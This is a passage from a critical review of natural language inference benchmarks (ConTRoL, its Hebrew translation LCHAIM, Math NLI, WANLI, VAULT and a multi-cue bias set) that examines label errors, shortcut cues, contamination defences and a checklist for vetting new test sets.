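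The next hypothesis for the same passage is that no hour-long drama remained on the air. It is labeled a contradiction but should be neutral, since the two surviving shows that are not sitcoms could both be news magazines. Liu and colleagues also make a mistake in discussing a puzzle about three athletes. They write that Josie was not the best with the javelin, but the clues give her the first prize. Tanya's javelin prize matches Anne's swimming prize, and Anne's javelin prize matches Josie's swimming prize. Tanya won the swimming, so neither she nor Anne can have won the javelin. The paper prints too few items to estimate an error rate, but these two show that exam questions need checking too.

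Four people with postgraduate education averaged 87.1% on 300 items. Liu and colleagues also report a human "ceiling" of 94.4%, the share of items that at least one of the four got right. This figure is not the highest accuracy the labels allow, because four people guessing at random among three answers would include at least one correct guess on 80% of items (1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80).

The best system in 2020 scored 61.0% on ConTRoL. It was BART, a pretrained network trained further on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI and then on ConTRoL. The low score partly reflects a technical limit. Every model except Longformer could process at most 512 tokens, so the relevant sentence in a long passage might have been cut off. The accuracy of BART trained only on ConTRoL dropped from about 65% on passages under 500 words to 40% on those over 3,000. But Longformer, which could process 3,000 tokens, still scored only 49.9%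 overall, so the cutoff does not fully explain the low scores.

Some of the difficulty does come from inference. BART scored 75% on items that depend on what a phrase refers to and 43% on those that need logical reasoning. But it also scored 43% on items that combine information from several paragraphs, which tend to be long. A natural collection of passages can't fully separate the effects of length and inference, but a synthetic test can do so by changing one property at a time. *CogniLoad* (2025) sets length, difficulty and distracting material separately. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's score on it fell from 97% to 27% as the length setting rose from 20 to 250.

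ConTRoL's hypotheses seem to contain few cues to the label. Models that saw only the hypothesis scored between 36% and 44%. The labels are not evenly balanced, so always choosing the most common one would score above one third. The results by label for a translated version imply that about 41% of its test items are entailed, so always answering "entailment" would do nearly as well as the best hypothesis-only model.

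The evidence on word overlap is weaker. Liu and colleagues report an overlap of 4–5% for each label and conclude that matching words won't solve the test. Their measure divides the shared words by all the different words in the two texts, so it is always small when one text is far longer than the other. If a premise has 200 different words and a hypothesis takes all 12 of its words from it, the overlap is only 6%. Rajaee's group measured the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, which would be more informative here.

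### ConTRoL in Hebrew

Malul, Perets and colleagues (2025) made LCHAIM, the translated version of ConTRoL, by running the whole dataset through Amazon's translation service. Two annotators read each of 200 sampled items and judged the original label still valid in 97.8% of cases. The group also translated the texts back into English and discarded those that differed too much from the original. These checks can find errors that translation introduced, but an item whose label was already wrong in English can pass both.

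| System | LCHAIM accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | about 41% |
| LongHero, a Hebrew encoder for long texts, trained on short pairs and then LCHAIM | 52.2% |
| Gemma-9B, no examples | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 60.1% |
| Four Hebrew speakers, on 200 items | 85.0% |

LongHero reached 83.9% on a Hebrew set with short premises when the group trained it on both sets in the opposite order. Hebrew itself is therefore not the main obstacle, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to length rather than reasoning. Giving models only the sentences each item needs, and then the full passage, would test this directly. The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on ConTRoL or LCHAIM, and GPT-4o is too old to stand in for them.

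### Specialist text

Encoders trained on everyday sentence pairs often do badly on professional documents. *Privacy Washing* (2026) cites a DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI that scored 66.3% in a 2023 contest on inferences from statutes, compared with over 90% for such models on general sets. This gap could come from legal vocabulary, unstated points of law, or harder inferences. Adding the necessary definitions to the premise would reduce the need for legal knowledge, so the remaining errors would be more likely to come from inference.

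*Math Natural Language Inference* uses sentences with specialist language but aims for inferences that a reader can judge without knowing what the technical terms mean. Three team members took 31 sentences from the abstracts of a journal on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis for every sentence, giving 3 × 3 × 31 = 279 pairs.

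Ten LLMs scored between 71.0% (Llama 2) and 91.0% (Claude 3). With 279 items, chance alone could move the highest score by more than three points either way. Most models did well on entailments and contradictions and worse on neutral pairs. Llama 3, for example, got 48% of the neutral pairs right and called 35% of them contradictions.

Several of the hardest pairs are hard because the label is debatable. The first five LLMs tested all predicted that "magnetic monopoles form an abelian group" entails "monopoles form an abelian group". The team's label is neutral, because there might be monopoles of another kind. On another pair, the mathematicians accepted that working through "numerous examples" entails working through two, but the LLMs did not predict entailment. The team reconsidered a pair when at least four of the first five LLMs gave a different label, and dropped it if the mathematicians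 found it controversial. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can raise scores, because the team would not have reviewed a bad label that the LLMs happened to match.

The team also tested whether LLMs could replace human labellers. GPT-4 wrote new hypotheses, and mathematicians labelled 89 of the resulting pairs. Five other LLMs all gave the same label on 65 of them. That label matched at least one mathematician's on 57 of the 65 (88%) and all the mathematicians' on 50 (77%). The paper describes this as a majority vote roughly as good as human labels in some settings, but the figures cover only unanimous votes. They exclude the 24 pairs on which the LLMs disagreed, which is probably where human opinion matters most.

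The LLMs sometimes failed even when the premise and hypothesis were the same sentence, though only on 3 of 2,312 pairs in the larger of two trials. One model answered "neutral" and explained that identical statements neither entail nor contradict each other. In another check, the team replaced every premise with "Right adjoints preserve limits", which is unrelated to most of the hypotheses. Four LLMs then answered "neutral" at least 96% of the time, so they weren't simply reacting to the hypothesis. The hypotheses could still contain cues that would let a classifier trained on them guess the labels.

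### Several misleading cues in one item

HANS tests one family of cues at a time. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, built a set in which five cues all point towards entailment:

- the hypothesis is shorter than the premise by more than five words
- over 80% of the words overlap
- an automatic measure rates the two texts as very similar in meaning
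- one of them contains a speculative word such as "might" or "probably"
- the hypothesis says "he" of someone in a mostly male occupation

To choose the cues, the researchers tested GPT-5.1 on sets of pairs that shared a feature and had equal numbers of each label, and kept the features that made it answer "entailment" too often. They then filled four pairs of templates with 30 names used for both sexes, 87 occupations, six speculative words and 200 pairs of verb phrases. GPT-4o wrote the verb phrases, and three of the researchers checked them. The finished set has 6,000 items, with equal numbers of each label. In a second set of 6,000, each item has three of the five cues.

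| Model | Three cues: direct answer / reasoning first | Five cues: direct answer / reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% / 71.4% | 53.2% / 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% / 81.7% | 54.7% / 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% / 87.9% | 55.8% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% / 82.3% | 61.1% / 63.4% |

Recent reasoning models still score this low on only a few NLI tests, but the labels on this test's neutral items are doubtful. In one item, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the entire city to document its architecture and road layouts. The hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features." The label is neutral because Alex may be a woman. Most readers would take "he" to mean Alex and accept the hypothesis, much as SNLI's annotators took both sentences of a pair to describe the same event. In the templates for the other two labels,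 the premise itself calls the person "he".

A model that read all the neutral items this way and got everything else right would score 66.7%, slightly above the best score in the table. The neutral items could account for most of the errors, but not all of them. GPT-5.1 scored 57.1% when it reasoned first, so even if it missed every neutral item, it must also have missed about 14% of the others. Sun and colleagues give no human score that would show how people read the neutral items.

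The same doubt affects their main claim, that models get worse as cues accumulate. If they chose the three cues at random, "he" with a mostly male occupation would appear in 60% of the three-cue items and in all of the five-cue items. A third of the labels in the preliminary tests were neutral. The occupation cue alone cut GPT-5.1's "neutral" answers to 6%, while high word overlap cut them to 21%. Part of the drop from three cues to five may therefore come from the occupation cue. Asking people to label a few hundred of the items, or repeating the experiment without that cue, would help settle the question.

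### Items that a model drafts and people check

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write new items and people to judge them. The method has four stages.

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on MNLI and recorded its confidence in each correct label as training progressed. They picked the quarter of the examples on which its confidence varied most, and found four similar examples with the same label for each one.
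2. GPT-3 read each group of five and wrote new pairs in the same pattern. One group had "5 percent" in the premise and "95 percent" in the hypothesis, and GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied."
3. A program removed copies and other obvious failures from the 372,404 results, then kept the half on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between stages of its training.
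4. Two crowdworkers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. They could label a pair, revise it or discard it.

The final dataset has 107,885 items, 5,000 of them for testing. At $0.12 per review and $678 for GPT-3, each item cost about $0.27, roughly a quarter of the cost of an ANLI item. The hypotheses still contain cues to the label, but weaker ones than MNLI's. With the labels balanced, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% for one trained on the same amount of MNLI data. A premise-only classifier scored 42.9%. In MNLI, the premise alone cannot help predict the label, because workers wrote a hypothesis for every label for each premise.

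The labels are WANLI's main weakness. When the two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, which measures agreement beyond chance:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With WANLI's mix of labels, chance agreement is about 39%, so the workers must have agreed on about 76% of items and disagreed on 24%. If one of the two labels is right in each disagreement, choosing between them at random would make about 12% of all labels wrong and limit measured accuracy to about 88%. The best score in the 2022 experiments was 75.8%, by a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI and WANLI. The formula for label errors would put its true accuracy nearer 85%.

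When two of the researchers labelled 80 of the WANLI items on which the two workers had disagreed, they agreed with each other only 49% of the time, so a third worker would not have resolved many of these disputes. In one item, the label depends on whether a crime rate that fell by "almost half" has "not dropped by half". Selecting items on which a model's predictions are unstable may also select items that people find unclear, so some of WANLI's difficulty is probably due to ambiguity.

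### Items that a program writes to fool a small model

People wrote and checked ANLI's items. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process, starting from a premise and a target label.

1. **Retrieval.** The program finds solved SNLI examples with similar premises, the same number for each label. It scores similarity of meaning and shared words separately, puts both scores on a common scale, and adds them with weights of 0.83 and 0.17.
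2. **Generation.** Llama 4 Scout reads these examples and writes a hypothesis that is supposed to have the target label.
3. **Filtering.** The model under attack labels the new pair. The program keeps the pair only if the model gets it wrong.
4. **Validation.** Three other LLMs (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 32B) label the pair, which survives only if all three choose the target label.
5. **Retraining.** The surviving pairs join the training data, and the cycle starts again with the retrained model.

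The attacked model is a RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, trained on SNLI. The items it gets wrong are not necessarily hard for a current LLM. In one printed example, Llama was given pairs about an older man drinking orange juice and had to write a contradiction, and it wrote "The coffee shop is empty."

The validation step makes the surviving items even easier for LLMs. Suppose that 30% of the candidates are hard, and that each judge independently gives the intended label to 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. All three judges then give the intended label to 86% of the easy items (0.95³) and 22% of the hard ones (0.6³), so hard items fall from 30% of the candidates to about 10% of the survivors. The three judges would score 100% on a test made of the survivors if they repeated their answers.

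Kazoom and colleagues report that VAULT kept 16,147 items with one judge, 9,312 with two and 6,438 with three. Stricter validation made the items better for training, raising RoBERTa's SNLI score from 91.0% with one judge to 92.1% with three. They acknowledge that requiring unanimity may discard borderline cases. If all three judges share the generator's mistake, validation can't remove the item, and a person would have to catch it.

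*VAULT* reports that training on these items raised RoBERTa from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI, and from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI. The ANLI figures are hard to believe. In the *WANLI* experiments, a larger RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 32% on ANLI. In *VAULT*'s own comparison, the best score by a model trained on a large synthetic set was 58%, from the much larger T5-XXL. A score of 81.0% would also beat Grok 4.7's 77.9%. Until someone explains the baseline or repeats the result, the 81.0% is poor evidence that ANLI is nearly solved.

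Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, added a way to choose among the failures. After validation, a program groups similar failures into clusters, which might correspond to negation, numbers or mistaken names. A small network then decides which clusters to use for retraining. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that looks at a description of each option, makes a choice and adjusts to the reward. Here the reward is

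- reward = gain on a robustness set − penalty for getting worse on ordinary data − penalty for the amount of data used

All the clusters chosen in a round receive the same reward, so it takes many rounds to learn which ones helped. The clusters could be useful to a test maker, who needs to know what kinds of item a set contains. The published results don't show that choosing among the clusters helps, since the main NLI results match VAULT's to two decimal places.

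The designs differ most in who checks the labels and in how old the best scores are.

| Set | Test items | Label check | Best score on record | Likely sources of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTRoL | 804 | exam answers | 61.0% (2020) | inference, length, some wrong labels |
| LCHAIM | 836 | two readers per item for a sample of 200 | 60.1% (2025, GPT-4o) | the same, and translation |
| Math NLI | 279 | mathematicians reviewed pairs that most LLMs missed | 91.0% (2025, Claude 3) | disputed labels, technical usage |
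| Multi-bias set, five cues | 6,000 | three researchers checked the verb phrases | 63.4% (2026, Claude Opus 4.7) | misleading cues, a debatable neutral label |
| WANLI | 5,000 | two workers, random choice if they differed | 75.8% (2022, RoBERTa) | inference, ambiguity |
| VAULT | none (training data) | three LLMs | – | weaknesses of one small encoder |

### Dates, private items and renewal

All of these sets lose value once their items enter training data. Test makers have three main defences.

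A date cut-off means using only premises published after a model's training data ends, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for their 368 items. The model can't have memorised those pairs or read about the events they describe. But this protection lasts only until developers train the next model. Developers also don't always say when their training data ends, and a model with web search can still find the source of a premise. New premises also don't remove shortcuts that come from the instructions given to item writers.

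Keeping the items private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. Anyone can find the mistake about the television shows because Liu and colleagues printed the item. Testing a hosted model still discloses each premise and hypothesis, though not the label, to the company that runs it. Repeated scoring can also leak information. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model that are all truly 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score nearly 92% on 1,000 private items by luck. Limiting submissions reduces this effect.

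Replacing the items on a regular schedule limits the damage from leaks and removes items whose answers have changed over time. However, the makers have to pay for writing and checking each round, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. If model A gets 82% in spring and model B gets 86% in autumn, B may be better or the autumn items may be easier. Running A on the autumn items would show which, but this is impossible if A's developer has withdrawn it, so the makers might also carry some private items over from one round to the next.

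*GLoRE* (2023) introduces a collection of logical reasoning tests and promises to maintain it continually. Maintenance helps against contamination only if it includes replacing test items as well as adding scores for new models.

### A worked checklist for a new set

Suppose researchers write 1,200 pairs from news articles, 400 for each label. The premises are full articles of about 500 words, and a new model scores 87.6%. The researchers can run five checks before they decide whether the set is hard or the model is weak. The results below are invented.

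| Check | How to do it | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only score | Train a classifier on four fifths of the hypotheses, test it on the rest, and rotate. | 45%, with chance at 33% | The hypotheses contain cues. The model scores 92% on the items the classifier gets right and 84% on the others. |
| Overlap score | Find the pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, and score each label separately. | 97% on 100 entailed pairs, 78% on 100 others | The model still leans towards "entailment" when overlap is complete. |
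| Several labels per item | Ask five readers to label every pair. | At least four agree on 1,020 pairs; 180 are split. | If 25–32% of the split labels are wrong, as in ChaosNLI, the ceiling is 95–96%. |
| Results by subtype | Divide the items by the inference they need, and test each with the full article and with only the relevant sentences. | Numbers: 78% full, 93% short. Other types: about 91% full, 94% short. | Most of the lost points come from finding the right figure in a long text. |
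| Date | Compare the date of each article with the end of the model's training data. | The oldest article is from 1 October 2026; the training data ends in August. | The model can't have seen the articles during training. |

The hypothesis-only result is far from chance, since the standard error on 1,200 items is about 1.4 points. The researchers should look for the words responsible and rewrite the hypotheses that contain them. As with the easy and hard parts of SNLI, the eight-point difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the model uses the cues.

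With short premises, the model averages about 94%, one or two points below the ceiling. The set is therefore close to saturated as a test of these inferences, and the full articles are harder mainly because they are long. Researchers can keep the articles to test reading of long documents, but they need different hypotheses for a harder test of inference.

For text from law or mathematics, researchers could run the same comparison with and without a short glossary in the premise. A large gain from the glossary would mean that the model had lacked vocabulary or background knowledge. Human readers should also see both versions, because a glossary can settle a disputed label as well as help the model.
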